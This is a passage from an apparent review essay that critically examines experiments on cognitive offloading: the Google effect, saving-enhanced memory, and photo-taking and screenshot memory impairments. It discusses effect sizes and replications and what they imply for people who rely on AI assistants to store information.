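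Nagam's other experiment adds a little support. Twenty pupils had ten minutes to read 30 statements in an online form, half marked "Will Be Saved" and half "Will Be Erased". They later recalled about 25% of the statements marked for erasure and 14% of those marked as saved. As in 2011, telling pupils to remember the statements made no significant difference. Nagam compared recall of the two kinds of statement separately for pupils with and without that instruction. The difference was significant in both groups, but only with one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. The usual two-tailed tests would give p values of about 0.10 and 0.09.

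Nagam writes that the sample size was not a limitation because the results were significant, but significant results from such small studies are often exaggerated. The pupils could also see the labels while they studied, so they may have decided to spend their ten minutes on the statements that were about to disappear. That would be a sensible strategy, but it differs from paying less attention to each statement while typing it.

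*Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) examined the benefits of saving, but in the last of its three experiments, people remembered verbal material less well if they had saved it.

### The same loss with pen and paper

Soon after the 2011 paper appeared, The Psychologist pointed out that students might have forgotten just as much if they had written the trivia in notebooks or told it to friends. The best evidence that offloading weakens memory comes from a pen-and-paper experiment by Megan Kelly and Evan Risko at the University of Waterloo.

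Each of 192 students saw four lists of 19 words, one word every few seconds. The students wrote down each word, put the sheet in a folder, and about 15 seconds later typed out the list. For the first three lists, they could copy from the sheet, and they got about nine words in ten right. Before the fourth list, half the students were told that they would not be able to use the sheet. The others found out only when the test began.

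The students who had been warned recalled 54% of the last list, about ten words. Those who expected to have the sheet recalled 30%, about six. The difference is very large (*d* of about 1.4). The study was preregistered, but the plan did not include this comparison.

| Experiment | People | External store | Test | Store not expected | Store expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 60 | Computer | Recall of 40 statements | 29–31% | 19–22% |
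| Sparrow and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 28 | Computer | Recognition of 30 statements | 93% | 85–88% |
| Nagam | 20 | Online form | Recall of 30 statements | 24–26% | 13–15% |
| Kelly and Risko | 192 | Sheet of paper | Recall of 19 words | 54% | 30% |

The difference was probably larger than in Sparrow's Experiment 2 because everyone in Kelly and Risko's experiment knew a test was coming and had already used the sheet successfully three times. In Experiment 2, students had only the experimenters' word that the computer would save anything, and half of them weren't told to remember. Kelly and Risko used paper, so their experiment doesn't strictly test the Google effect, but it does suggest that the effect, where it occurs, has little to do with Google or even with computers.

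### Less effort, and what people remember anyway

Sparrow and colleagues connected their result to directed forgetting, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s. In a typical experiment, people see a series of words, each with a cue to remember or forget it. They then try to recall all the words, and remember fewer of the ones they were told to forget. A message that the computer has saved something may work like a cue to forget.

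People might forget such material because they make less effort to learn it. People usually recall the first few words of a list best, partly because they have more time to rehearse them. If they rehearse less when they expect to have the list, their recall should drop most for those early words. On ordinary lists, Kelly and Risko compared people who expected to have the list with people who did not, and found a gap of 34 percentage points for the first two words and 22 for the middle two. The difference between these gaps was just significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.17). The contrast between the beginning and the end of the list was clearer, though the researchers had not planned to test it.

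For half the students, one word in the middle of each list appeared in large red letters. On the final list, about 71% of those who expected to have the sheet recalled the red word, compared with about 77% of those who did not. For the other words on the list, the figures were about 27% and 52%. A red word among white ones stands out, so people remember it fairly well even when they make little effort to learn it. One red word per list was too few to measure precisely how much smaller the loss was, and a comparison with an ordinary word in the same position was not statistically significant. Two earlier experiments by Kelly and Risko also found that unusual words stayed memorable. Related work from the same laboratory suggests that the gist of a list survives better than its individual words.

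Kelly and Risko explain the reduced effort using models of how people decide when to stop studying. In these models, a person compares what she knows with what she needs to know and stops when she sees no gap. Someone with a trusted list may count its contents as things she already knows, so she sees no reason to study them. If she treats the list as a backup and tries to learn the words anyway, the list should impair her memory much less.

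The students' accounts fit this explanation. After the test, Kelly and Risko asked them how much they had planned to rely on the sheet for the last list, on a five-point scale from only the sheet to only their own memory. Among those who had expected to have the sheet, each step towards memory was associated with recalling about seven percentage points more of the list. But because they answered after the test, a poor score may have led some of them to say they had been counting on the sheet.

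### When does trying to remember help?

This explanation also suggests why the instruction to remember made no difference in 2011. Sparrow's students could try to follow it and still believe the computer had saved everything. Kelly and Risko's warning gave students a much better reason to make an effort, because they knew they would have only their memory to rely on.

Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, tested the role of intention with a different task. People copied a pattern of coloured squares from one part of a screen to another. They could memorise several squares at a time or offload by repeatedly looking back at the original. In the first experiment, with 172 people, the researchers made looking back harder for some participants. Those participants looked back less and copied less well, but remembered the patterns more accurately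 in a surprise test.

Knowing about the test did not always remove this loss. In a second experiment with another 172 people, offloading was still associated with poorer memory when participants knew that a test was coming. In a third, the researchers forced some people to offload as much as possible, and those who knew about the test made up for almost all of the loss. People can therefore learn information while storing it externally, but telling them about a test doesn't reliably make them do so.

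### When people trust the store too much

People who rely on a store may also fail to notice when its contents change. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the Perceived Reliability of an External Memory Store Reduces Susceptibility*, asked 32 students to type lists of words into a file, which they could open during a later memory test. After three normal rounds, a researcher secretly added a word to the fourth list while the students were doing arithmetic. In the test, 94% of the students accepted the added word as one they had seen.

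The researchers then told the students that they had tampered with the file, and moments later added a word to the fifth list too. This time 72% accepted the added word, a barely significant drop (p = 0.046). All of the students accepted the genuine word used for comparison, so they had not become suspicious of everything. Some of those who accepted the added word may have still trusted the file. Others may have doubted it but not remembered the list well enough to check.

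### An AI system as the store

If people treat an AI assistant like the computers and sheets of paper in these experiments, they should remember less of what they expect it to keep. A manager whose assistant takes the minutes might remember fewer of the decisions from those meetings, though she would probably still remember an uncomfortable argument. Her memory for everything else should be unaffected. The students who received Kelly and Risko's warning had just relied on a sheet of paper for three lists, yet they recalled more than half of the fourth. The experiment had no group that never used the sheet, so it can't rule out a small lasting effect, but the students could clearly still memorise words.

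How much the manager forgets should depend on whether she trusts the assistant to keep the information. The workers Meske and colleagues interviewed had good reason to remember important details themselves, because their AI kept nothing between conversations. They would have less reason to do so with a system that saved information. Researchers could test this by giving people the same assistant and telling only some of them that it would save the conversation. Schooler and Storm's results suggest that the two groups would differ only if the assistant also proved reliable in practice.

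*Explanatory machine learning for justified trust in human-AI collaboration* applies the same reasoning to Dare2Del, an AI system that recommends which computer files to delete. The researchers cite the 2011 findings to argue that people will forget a file only if they trust the system's judgement that they won't need it. They therefore tested whether explaining each recommendation helps people forget the file as well as delete it.

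The loss could be more serious with an AI system than with paper, because paper returns exactly what a person wrote, while an AI system may summarise or reword it and can get it wrong. Students in Pereira and colleagues' study missed a word added to a list they had typed only minutes earlier. Someone who paid little attention to a report because the AI had a copy may be just as unlikely to notice an error in the AI's summary.

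These experiments also suggest how to prevent the loss. Asking people to remember what they give an AI system probably won't help much if they still expect to have it later. Telling them they won't have it later should work better, at least for material they read or typed themselves. Essay writers who can't recall text that AI helped them write are a different case, because they may never have worked out those sentences.

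## Does saving one thing help people remember another?

Someone who stops trying to remember a saved file might have more attention for whatever comes next. Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested this idea in three experiments, which they published in 2015 as *Saving-Enhanced Memory*.

### Studying two files and saving one

Stone and Storm, in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, their manuscript of the same work, describe the procedure of the first experiment:

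1. The student opens file A, a list of ten common nouns, and studies it for 20 seconds.
2. The experimenter tells the student either to save file A in a personal folder or to close it without saving.
3. The student opens file B, which lists ten other nouns, studies it for 20 seconds and closes it.
4. For 20 seconds, the student counts backwards in threes from a three-digit number. This makes it hard to rehearse the words.
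5. The student has 30 seconds to recall the words in file B.
6. A student who saved file A reopens it and studies it again. Everyone then recalls the words in file A.

Each of the 20 students did this six times with new lists, and saved file A in three of those rounds. They knew the rules in advance, so after saving file A they could safely forget its words until step 6. In the other rounds, they had to remember those words while they studied and recalled file B.

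Students recalled 43% of the words in file B after saving file A and 33% after closing file A without saving it, a gain of 10 percentage points (95% interval 3 to 17). Stone and Storm did not compare memory for file A, because students studied that file twice when they saved it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether saving file A made students remember less of it.

The second experiment, with 48 students and lists of eight words, tested whether the benefit depends on trust. Stone and Storm warned all the students that saving sometimes failed. Saving always worked for half of them, who recalled 39% of file B after saving and 30% after not saving. The other half got an error message every time they tried to reopen file A, and recalled 35% either way. The Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information*, attributed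 the difference to what students had been told about reliability, but both groups had heard the same warning and differed in whether saving worked. Both groups clicked through the same steps to save, so the extra pause that saving added between the two files can't explain the benefit.

In the third experiment, file A contained eight words for 20 of the students and two for the other 20. When file A had eight words, students recalled 44% of file B after saving file A and 30% after not saving it. When file A had two words, they recalled 48% and 49%, respectively.

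### Interference and working memory

Storm and Stone explained the benefit by proactive interference, in which older material makes newer material harder to learn or remember. For example, a person who has just changed her phone number may keep giving the old one. Students who are still rehearsing file A may find it harder to learn the words in file B or to pick them out later. Saving file A lets them stop rehearsing it.

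This explains why the benefit disappeared in two conditions. Students who couldn't rely on the folder had to keep rehearsing file A even after saving it, and a file A of only two words was too short to interfere much. When students had not saved file A, they recalled 49% of file B if file A had two words, but 30% if it had eight. Saving the eight-word file recovered 14 of those 19 percentage points. The comparison is rough because it is between different groups of 20 students.

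But the same results would follow if file A took up room in working memory. Yannick Runge, Christian Frings and Tobias Tempel found evidence for this in *Saving-enhanced performance* (2019). They replicated the benefit for word lists and also tested people on modular arithmetic, such as deciding whether 43 and 19 leave the same remainder when divided by 6 (both leave 1). People solved more of these problems when they had been able to save a word list beforehand. They were unlikely to confuse nouns with sums, so the benefit can't come only from avoiding mix-ups between similar material.

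Popov, Marevic and colleagues (2019) found a similar benefit without any saving. In two experiments, with 138 and 33 people, participants recalled a pair of words better if they had just been told to forget the previous pair. The benefit grew with the number of preceding pairs they had been told to forget. This makes sense if learning each pair uses up part of a limited supply of working memory.

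Interference probably still contributes. In *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory*, Runge, Frings and Tempel extended the effect to sequences of finger movements and concluded that saving both helps people take in the new material and reduces interference when they try to recall it. If saving reduces interference, the order of recall should matter, and two studies found that it does. Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of the saving-enhanced memory effect*, found the benefit only when people saved the first list and recalled it after the second. If they recalled the first list before the second, its words were fresh again and could interfere. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, had people save some of the words in a single list and found a larger benefit for those who recalled the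 unsaved words first.

### The benefit shrinks in later studies

Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, tested 50 students at Purchase College in New York. They printed Storm and Stone's lists on paper and had students either file the first list in a folder or shred it. Students recalled 3.89 words from the second list after filing the first and 3.29 after shredding it, a significant difference (p = 0.002) which shows that the benefit doesn't depend on computers. Despite the title, only the storage was closer to real life. The students still had to memorise ten unrelated nouns in 20 seconds, which few people need to do outside a laboratory.

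The most informative failure to find this effect appears in *Electrophysiological correlates of saving-enhanced memory* (2021), by Runge and Frings, who work in Trier, Germany, and their colleagues. They submitted their plan as a registered report, so the journal reviewed and accepted it before they collected any data. They tested 52 people while recording the brain's electrical activity. People recalled 4.93 words after saving and 4.72 after not saving. The difference was not significant (p = 0.12), and the brain recordings showed no difference either.

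| Experiment | People | Recall of new list, old list not saved | Recall of new list, old list saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone and Storm, Experiment 1 | 20 | 33% | 43% |
| Stone and Storm, Experiment 2, saving works | 24 | 30% | 39% |
| Stone and Storm, Experiment 2, saving fails | 24 | 35% | 35% |
| Stone and Storm, Experiment 3, eight-word file A | 20 | 30% | 44% |
| Stone and Storm, Experiment 3, two-word file A | 20 | 49% | 48% |
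| Flusberg and Ramos | 50 | 33% | 39% |
| Runge and colleagues | 52 | 47% | 49% |

Runge and colleagues suggest that their procedure may have weakened the effect. They had to show words one at a time to match each word to brain activity. Each list therefore took 40 seconds, compared with 15 seconds for eight words in the 2019 study, and people may study differently at that pace. They also acknowledge that publication bias may have exaggerated the earlier results.

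The effect sizes support that second explanation. The average gain divided by the standard deviation of individual gains (*d*) was between 0.72 and 0.93 in Storm and Stone's 2015 experiments, 0.47 for Flusberg and Ramos, 0.36 in Trier in 2019 and 0.16 in the registered report. If the true value is 0.36, an experiment with 20 people would detect it only about a third of the time, and three experiments the size of Storm and Stone's would all detect it about one time in 25. Storm and Stone therefore either used a procedure that produced an unusually strong effect or were lucky.

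The registered report is evidence against an effect as large as the original one, but it provides little evidence about whether a smaller effect exists. By a rough calculation, its data are only about 1.4 times as likely with no effect as with an effect of *d* = 0.36. Detecting an effect of *d* = 0.16 with 80% power would take about 230 people, more than four times as many as took part.

The teams at Purchase and Trier are independent of Storm's laboratory. So are Tsai and colleagues, whose two preregistered online experiments found the benefit under the conditions described above. With the registered report included, the preregistered evidence is mixed but mostly favourable. The benefit is probably real when people trust the storage, have a lot to remember and use the new material before going back to the old. It is probably smaller than first reported.

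### A few minutes of freed capacity

In these experiments, saving something helped people remember at most about one more word in seven, or solve a few more sums, within minutes. Nobody tested whether people who save a lot learn more over a school term. In the press release, Storm suggested that saving might also help people "think of new ideas and solve difficult problems". The arithmetic results offer some support for the claim about solving problems, but none of these experiments asked anyone to think of a new idea.

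Even on arithmetic, the benefit may not last long. *A functional near-infrared spectroscopy study on the prefrontal correlates of cognitive offloading* (Geissler, Gauselmann and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 people with an AI-based assistant that organised and saved their research notes in a sidebar. Before each block of arithmetic, either the assistant saved the notes or the researchers deleted them. Saving made no overall difference to speed or accuracy. In an unplanned analysis, people answered the first five problems at least half a second faster after saving, but only in the first of two blocks. Blood oxygen measurements also suggested less activity after saving in part of the right prefrontal cortex, an area involved in working memory. People got only about half the problems right, so the arithmetic may have been too hard to reveal a benefit. In seven preregistered experiments with 892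 people, *Digital amnesia* (Fabrizio, Lurie and Westerman, 2026) found no consistent benefit of this kind from taking screenshots.

People don't necessarily use freed capacity to learn. In the pattern-copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, even people who had to offload and knew that a test was coming remembered no more than those who could choose how much to offload. Storm and Stone's students had an obvious use for any spare attention, because they had file B in front of them and expected a test, but a person who has just handed a report to a chatbot may have nothing comparable to learn.

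### What people do with the capacity AI frees

A direct test of the prediction would have some people hand material to an AI system and others keep it in mind, then give everyone something unrelated to learn. Recent experiments have mostly measured how hard people work when using AI, or how much they learn about the task it helped them with. These experiments bear on whether AI leaves people with spare mental capacity, but they test the prediction only indirectly.

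Saving one thing may not always help people remember another. People have to read and check what an AI system writes, which takes more effort than the few clicks needed to save a file. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) measured people's reaction times to a separate signal while they read computer code and then took a quiz on it. Slower reactions suggest that the main task is taking more attention. People reacted more slowly with AI assistance, and those who had used AI while reading also showed a higher workload during the quiz, which they took without it. They may have had to work harder to answer because they understood the code less well. Whatever the reason, this result is the opposite of what the prediction implies.

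*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026) found some sign of reduced effort. In the study, 55 computer science students did three programming tasks with either ChatGPT or an ordinary web search. As the tasks got harder, reported mental effort rose less in the ChatGPT group, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). Pupil and heart-rate measurements showed no clear difference, but the researchers lost a lot of that data. The ChatGPT group wrote better code but remembered less about it, scoring 39% on a quiz two days later, compared with 52% for the web search group. If ChatGPT did spare them effort, they don't seem to have used it to learn about the code. The quiz didn't cover anything unrelated, so we can't tell from it whether they would have learned something else better.

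In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players had a similar opportunity to learn while AI did some of the work. In a board game scored out of 64 discs, 111 people with AI assistance averaged about 27 discs, compared with 22 for 100 people without it. When the assisted players later played alone, their advantage fell to a quarter of a disc, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.55). AI help didn't make them worse players, but there is no sign that they used any spare capacity to improve.

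The best evidence for the prediction comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They randomly chose some students to have access to AI. Compared with the rest, these students reported spending 5.3 percentage points less of their time on writing and 4.4 points more on reading and searching. They also scored 7.2 points higher on a test without AI straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later difference was not quite significant (p = 0.068). Some students with AI access broke the rules during the first test, but none did during the second. The researchers estimate that this rule-breaking accounts for about a fifth of the gain on the first test.

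Students handed over some of the writing and read more, which is the reallocation optimists hope for. But 5.3% of 35 minutes is less than two minutes, which seems too little to explain the whole gain. Students most often used ChatGPT to explain concepts, and good explanations could raise scores without freeing any time. The students who had AI do the writing, and so presumably freed the most time, lost their advantage in essay quality by the following week. The experiment also set a topic and a fixed time to learn it, and offered prizes that depended partly on scores, whereas people at work or at home can finish early and do something else.

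*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea. Those who had used generative AI in the previous week said it reduced their working time by an average of 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. But workers who saved more time did not report producing more (the correlation was 0.008). Suh and Oh conclude that workers took most of the gain as leisure during working hours. That leisure is a benefit, but it is not the same as learning more. The figures are based on workers' own estimates, which may be too generous. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks.

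## Why do photographs and screenshots weaken memory?

Taking a photograph seems to weaken people's memory of what they photographed. Saving a word list can leave people with more attention for the next list, but taking a photograph seems to bring no benefit unless they look at the picture later. Henkel (2013), in *Point-and-Shoot Memories*, called this effect the photo-taking impairment after leading students around an art museum with a digital camera.

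### Two museum tours

In Henkel's first experiment, 27 students looked at each of 30 objects for 20 seconds, then either photographed it or went on looking for another 10 seconds. They knew that Henkel would later ask them what the objects looked like. The next day they answered multiple-choice questions about visual details, such as what a Tang dynasty warrior was holding. They got 55% right for objects they had photographed and 64% for objects they had only looked at. But when Henkel asked them to list everything they had seen, they recalled about the same share of the photographed objects (47%) as of the others (48%).

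Taking photos had used up some of the viewing time, so Henkel had another 46 students look at every object for a full 25 seconds before taking any photo of it. They still did worse on the objects they photographed (38%) than on those they only looked at (44%). When she asked them to zoom in on one part of an object, such as the warrior's hands, the loss disappeared (46%), and they remembered the parts outside the shot about as well as the part inside it. But they picked the right room, out of four, for 45% of these objects, compared with 74% of the objects they had only looked at.

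### Photos that people can't keep

Henkel suggested that students were counting on the camera to remember for them. If so, taking a photo they can't keep should not weaken their memory. Soares and Storm (2018), in *Forget in a Flash*, tested this with 42 students, who saw 15 paintings on a computer screen for 15 seconds each. The students looked at five paintings without photographing them, photographed five with a phone, and sent photos of five through Snapchat, a messaging app that doesn't keep the photo. They expected a test and believed they would have the saved photos to help them. They remembered fewer details of the paintings they had photographed with the phone than of those they had only looked at (*d* = 0.48, calculated from the published test statistics), and fewer still of those they had sent through Snapchat (*d* = 0.89).

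Snapchat takes longer to use, which left less of the 15 seconds for looking. In a second experiment, 51 students therefore got 15 seconds with each painting after they had finished with the phone. In one condition, they deleted each photo immediately. The memory loss was smaller but still significant, whether they kept the photos (*d* = 0.32) or deleted them (*d* = 0.41). Students had spent more time with the photographed paintings than with the ones they only looked at, and they knew the deleted photos were gone.

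When the researchers asked 31 students about taking photos, 52% thought it helped their memory and only 19% thought it hurt.

In *Does taking multiple photos lead to a photo-taking-impairment effect?*, Soares and Storm (2022) had people photograph paintings once, five times or not at all. *Our memory is worse for things we've photographed* (Young, 2022) reports that people remembered the photographed paintings less well, even when they had taken five different photos of each.

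### When people choose what to photograph

In all these experiments, the researchers chose what people would photograph. Barasch, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Photographic Memory*, let people choose for themselves and found that memory improved instead. In their first study, 294 people toured an exhibit of Etruscan artifacts with an audio guide, some with a camera and some without. Those with a camera later recognised 67% of the objects in a test, compared with 60% for those without.

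The camera group remembered slightly less of what the audio guide had told them, though not significantly. Across all the studies, having a camera improved memory for sights (*d* = 0.54) and weakened memory for sounds (*d* = 0.26). Barasch and colleagues concluded that people looking for something to photograph pay more attention to what they see and less to what they hear.

People with a camera did better even on the objects that the group photographed least, so the benefit probably isn't just that people photograph what interests them and would have remembered it anyway. In another study, people on a virtual gallery tour recognised 90% of the artworks if they clicked a button to take photos, 88% if they only imagined taking photos, and 81% if they did neither. These results suggest that the benefit comes from deciding what is worth a photo, and they give no sign that the click itself did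 any harm.

Lurie, Fabrizio and Westerman (2025) describe this benefit in *The cost of saving* as unique as far as they know, but other researchers have found one too. In the preprint *The effect of photo-taking on memory*, people remembered details of an exhibition better after 48 hours if they had photographed them. Choice again mattered, because photography neither helped nor hurt when the researchers specified which items to photograph. Evidence for the photo-taking impairment therefore comes from people who capture things on instruction, and even then the impairment doesn't always appear.

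### Three explanations, each with a problem

Divided attention is the most intuitive explanation. Using a camera takes attention away from the object, so a more demanding way of capturing it should weaken memory more. Lurie and colleagues tested this with students who believed they were in a study of how people experience art. The students later had to pick each picture out from two similar ones. In one study, 38 students remembered pictures about equally well whether they had photographed them with their own phone (63%) or an unfamiliar tablet (65%), and better if they had only looked (78%). In the next, 39 students recognised 76% of the pictures they had only viewed, 63% of those they had photographed with the tablet and 54% of those they had screenshotted by pressing three keys.

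Guessing alone would give 33%, so the raw scores understate the gap. Correcting for guessing, as with Sparrow's folders, gives 64% for viewing, 45% for photographs and 31% for screenshots. Taking a screenshot roughly halved what participants remembered compared with viewing, even though a separate group ranked it as easier than using the tablet. This is the main evidence against divided attention as the explanation.

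One weakness of this experiment is that students moved on whenever they liked. They spent about 3.5 seconds on each picture they screenshotted and 3.3 seconds on each one they only viewed. Finding and pressing the keys must have taken some of those 3.5 seconds, so they probably spent less time looking at the pictures they screenshotted. Henkel's second experiment and Soares and Storm's second experiment both guaranteed enough viewing time and still found a loss, but a smaller one. Shorter viewing time may therefore account for part of the large losses in self-paced experiments.

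A bigger problem for offloading, the explanation Henkel suggested, is that the effect of taking photos doesn't seem to depend on whether people expect to keep them. When people type trivia or study word lists, by contrast, the effects of saving depend on whether they trust the computer to save. In Lurie's study, taking photos impaired students' memory as much when they used the experimenters' tablet, which they had no reason to expect to see again, as when they used their own phone. Barasch and colleagues told some people their photos would be saved and others that theirs would be deleted, and the two groups remembered equally well.

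Offloading could still explain the memory loss if it happens automatically. People have saved so many things on their phones that taking a photo or screenshot may lead them to stop paying attention, even when they know the picture is gone. A survey by Lurie and colleagues gives this some support. They asked 306 students about the latest pictures on their phones, and the students said they had taken 31% of the screenshots and 19% of the photos so that the phone could hold information for them. This fits the larger memory loss from screenshots, but it doesn't show that habit causes the loss.

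Soares and Storm instead proposed attentional disengagement, in which taking a photo makes people withdraw from the whole experience, even after they put the phone down. They may feel that they have already taken the painting in, so they make less effort to study it. This would explain why neither deleting the photo nor having extra time to look prevented the loss.

This explanation fits Henkel's second experiment less well. Her students looked at each object for 25 seconds before she told them whether to photograph it, so withdrawing attention afterwards could only have stopped them from going over the object in their minds. Kristin Diehl and her colleagues found that people who take photos report feeling more engaged in what they are doing, though that research did not test memory.

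In *Does Taking Photographs Impair Your Memory?*, Braun, Croes and colleagues (2024) repeated Soares and Storm's second experiment online with 107 students, who captured paintings by clicking an icon. The study was preregistered and had a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original effect. The researchers did not find that capturing paintings weakened memory. Students answered 5.7 of 10 questions correctly about paintings they had only viewed and 5.8 about those they had captured, whether or not they expected to keep the picture.

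Braun and colleagues take this as support for attentional disengagement, but they use the term to mean a shift of attention from the painting to the phone, which is close to what Lurie and colleagues call divided attention. If capturing an image were itself enough to make people withdraw their attention, clicking the icon should have had the same effect. The students may not have believed that the icon saved anything, though this shouldn't matter if deleted photos impair memory as much as saved ones.

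### Seven experiments with screenshots

Whatever the cause, the memory loss might be worthwhile if people used the spared attention for something else. Fabrizio and colleagues looked for such a benefit. In most of their experiments, students viewed pictures of art on their own phones at their own pace and took screenshots when told to. After a distracting task, such as colouring in a pattern, they tried to pick out each picture from two similar ones. The main analyses included 766 of the 892 students.

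| Experiment | People analysed | Loss from screenshots (percentage points) | What else the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 10.7 | Nothing else | |
| 2 | 69 | 8.5 | Memory of which pictures they had captured | No benefit |
| 3 | 129 | 27.1 | Arithmetic afterwards | No benefit |
| 4 | 126 | 18.4 | Recognition of later pictures | No benefit |
| 5 | 125 | 3.8 (recall) | Recall of later pictures | Benefit only with lenient scoring |
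| 6 | 105 | 3.2 | Warning of a memory test | Similar loss with or without it |
| 7 | 179 | 6.7 | Expecting the test that day or in a month | Similar loss either way |

In Experiment 2, students also said whether they had viewed or screenshotted each picture. They were right about 71% of the pictures they had viewed and 54% of those they had screenshotted, which is barely better than chance. Fabrizio and colleagues interpret this to mean that people disengage from the context as well as the picture. But students answered "viewed" for about 59% of the pictures, though they had viewed only half. Anyone who answers "viewed" when unsure will score well on viewed pictures and badly on screenshotted ones. The result is therefore weak evidence that taking screenshots also impairs memory for context, though it gives no sign of a benefit.

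Students in Experiment 3 did the same kind of arithmetic that people in Trier had done better after saving a word list. Those who had taken screenshots solved 10.4 problems in a minute, compared with 11.6 for those who had only viewed the pictures. The difference was not significant, and the Bayes factor of 2 is only weak evidence for no effect. On the first five problems, where a short-lived benefit would be easiest to see, the screenshot group tended to be slower.

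Experiments 4 and 5 tested whether taking screenshots of one set of pictures helps people remember the next. In Experiment 4, students recognised 69% of the second set if they had screenshotted the first, and 71% if they had only viewed it. These similar scores count against a broad version of the disengagement explanation, because students who had just screenshotted 16 pictures paid normal attention to the next 16.

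Experiment 5 used simple drawings and had students recall the second set first, an order that favours finding a benefit. Under strict scoring, students who had taken screenshots did not differ significantly from those who hadn't. When the researchers also counted drawings that students had listed under the wrong set, the screenshot group recalled 18.7% of the second set and the others 15.6%, a difference of about one drawing out of 30. This difference was significant (p = 0.023), but the Bayes factor was only 1.07, which is almost no evidence either way. On the first set, the screenshot group did worse than the others by about twice that margin.

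These experiments make a large benefit unlikely, but they could have missed a small one. Each compared two groups of about 63 people, which gives only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.36. Unlike these, the experiments in which saving helped had people deliberately memorise short word lists, and each person tried both conditions.

### Knowing about the test

In the first five experiments, students didn't know their memory would be tested, so they had no reason to rely on their screenshots. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about deliberate offloading. In Experiment 6, the researchers warned half the students about the test. The warning did not improve memory overall, and the loss from taking screenshots was about 3 points with the warning and 4 without it. The loss among warned students was not statistically significant on its own.

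Experiment 7 gave students a better reason to rely on their phones. The researchers falsely promised everyone a chance to review the screenshots before the test, and told some that the test was a month away. Everyone took it about ten minutes later, without a review. If students were offloading on purpose, screenshots should have lowered scores more among those who expected to wait a month. Screenshots lowered their scores by 7 points and the others' by 6, and a Bayes factor of 10 favoured no difference between the groups.

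This is good evidence that the length of the wait didn't matter, but not that students ignored the promise of a review, because both groups received it. The loss was larger than among the students in Experiment 6 who knew about the test but hadn't been promised a review, as we would expect if students were offloading. But that comparison is between separate experiments, and the loss can vary between experiments even under almost the same conditions. When students had no warning of a test, it was about 11 points in Experiment 1 and 4 in Experiment 6.

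All the students in the seven experiments came from one pool at Binghamton University in New York, and their average age was about 19. The studies by Lurie and colleagues come from the same laboratory. Henkel found the memory loss elsewhere, as did Soares and Storm, but the finding that screenshots have no benefit depends on the Binghamton laboratory's work.

### Photographing lecture slides

Lecture slides resemble the documents that people give to AI systems more than paintings do, because students photograph slides to save information they will need. In *Snap & Write*, Trego, Soares and Ditta (2025) showed students short lectures on cheesemaking and printmaking and told them which slides to photograph. Students also took notes by hand during one of the two lectures.

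In a supervised laboratory, 216 students correctly answered 20% of questions about slides they had photographed and 23% of questions about the other slides. Taking notes raised scores from 20% to 23%. An earlier experiment with 46 students found that taking photos lowered scores only when students also took notes, and it found no benefit from notes.

The effect of photographs reversed online. The 192 students, who worked unsupervised, scored 31% on material shown on slides they had photographed and 26% on material shown on slides they had not. Trego and colleagues suggest that students' minds wander more online, and that being told to take a photo brings their attention back to the lecture. Another possible explanation is that some students looked at their photos during the test. The researchers excluded 90 people who admitted using their notes or photos, but if others did so without admitting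 it, the photographed slides would seem better remembered than they were. In the laboratory, students had no access to their phones during the test.

### Handing material to an AI system

None of the experiments described here tests whether simply giving a report to an AI tool, or saving a chatbot's answer, weakens memory in the same way. The closest is *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement* (2025), in which 30 people watched lecture videos and took notes with three levels of AI help: a running transcript, short summaries during the lecture, or finished notes every minute or two. The researchers judged engagement by a comprehension test and concluded that more assistance reduced it.

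That result is consistent with the prediction, but a simpler explanation is that people who receive finished notes have less reason to write their own. Writing notes helped in two of Trego and colleagues' three experiments. All three conditions also involved AI, so the study can't isolate the effect of capturing. A test that could would have everyone read the same document for the same time, and have some of them also upload it to a tool that they know will delete it and return nothing. If those who uploaded it remembered less than those who only read it, the photo-taking impairment would extend to AI.

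Whether choosing what to hand over helps memory may depend on why people hand it over. A visitor looking for the best object to photograph has to study the exhibits, which may be why choosing helped in Barasch's studies. Someone who uploads a 40-page report to avoid reading it is also choosing, but that choice doesn't make her look at the report more closely. If she remembers little of it, the likely reason is that she never read it, rather than anything that explains the effect of photographs.

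Meeting software that takes notes automatically is different because nobody has to capture anything. Braun and colleagues cite a 2017 campus-tour study by Niforatos and others, in which people remembered less after taking photos by hand but not when a wearable camera took them automatically. If the same is true of AI, automatic note-taking should avoid this loss. People might still listen less closely because they trust the software to keep the minutes, but that would be the Google effect.

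## Does looking things up make people overrate their own knowledge?

Forgetting what a search engine or chatbot supplied does less harm when people know they have forgotten it, because they can look it up again or admit that they aren't sure. If users overrate their own knowledge, as predicted, they often won't know they have forgotten, because they mistake what the tool supplied for what they could have produced themselves. To test this, researchers have to ask people about their unaided ability. Asking them to rate work they did with the tool isn't enough, because a student who thinks her chatbot-assisted essay deserves an A when it deserves a C may still know that she couldn't have written it alone.

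### Searching for zippers, rating tornadoes

The best-known evidence comes from *Searching for Explanations* (2015), in which Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported nine experiments. In the basic design, some people searched the internet for explanations of everyday things, such as how a zipper works, while others considered the same questions without the internet. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how well they could answer questions about other subjects, such as how tornadoes form. The people who had searched rated themselves higher, even though their searches were unrelated to those subjects.

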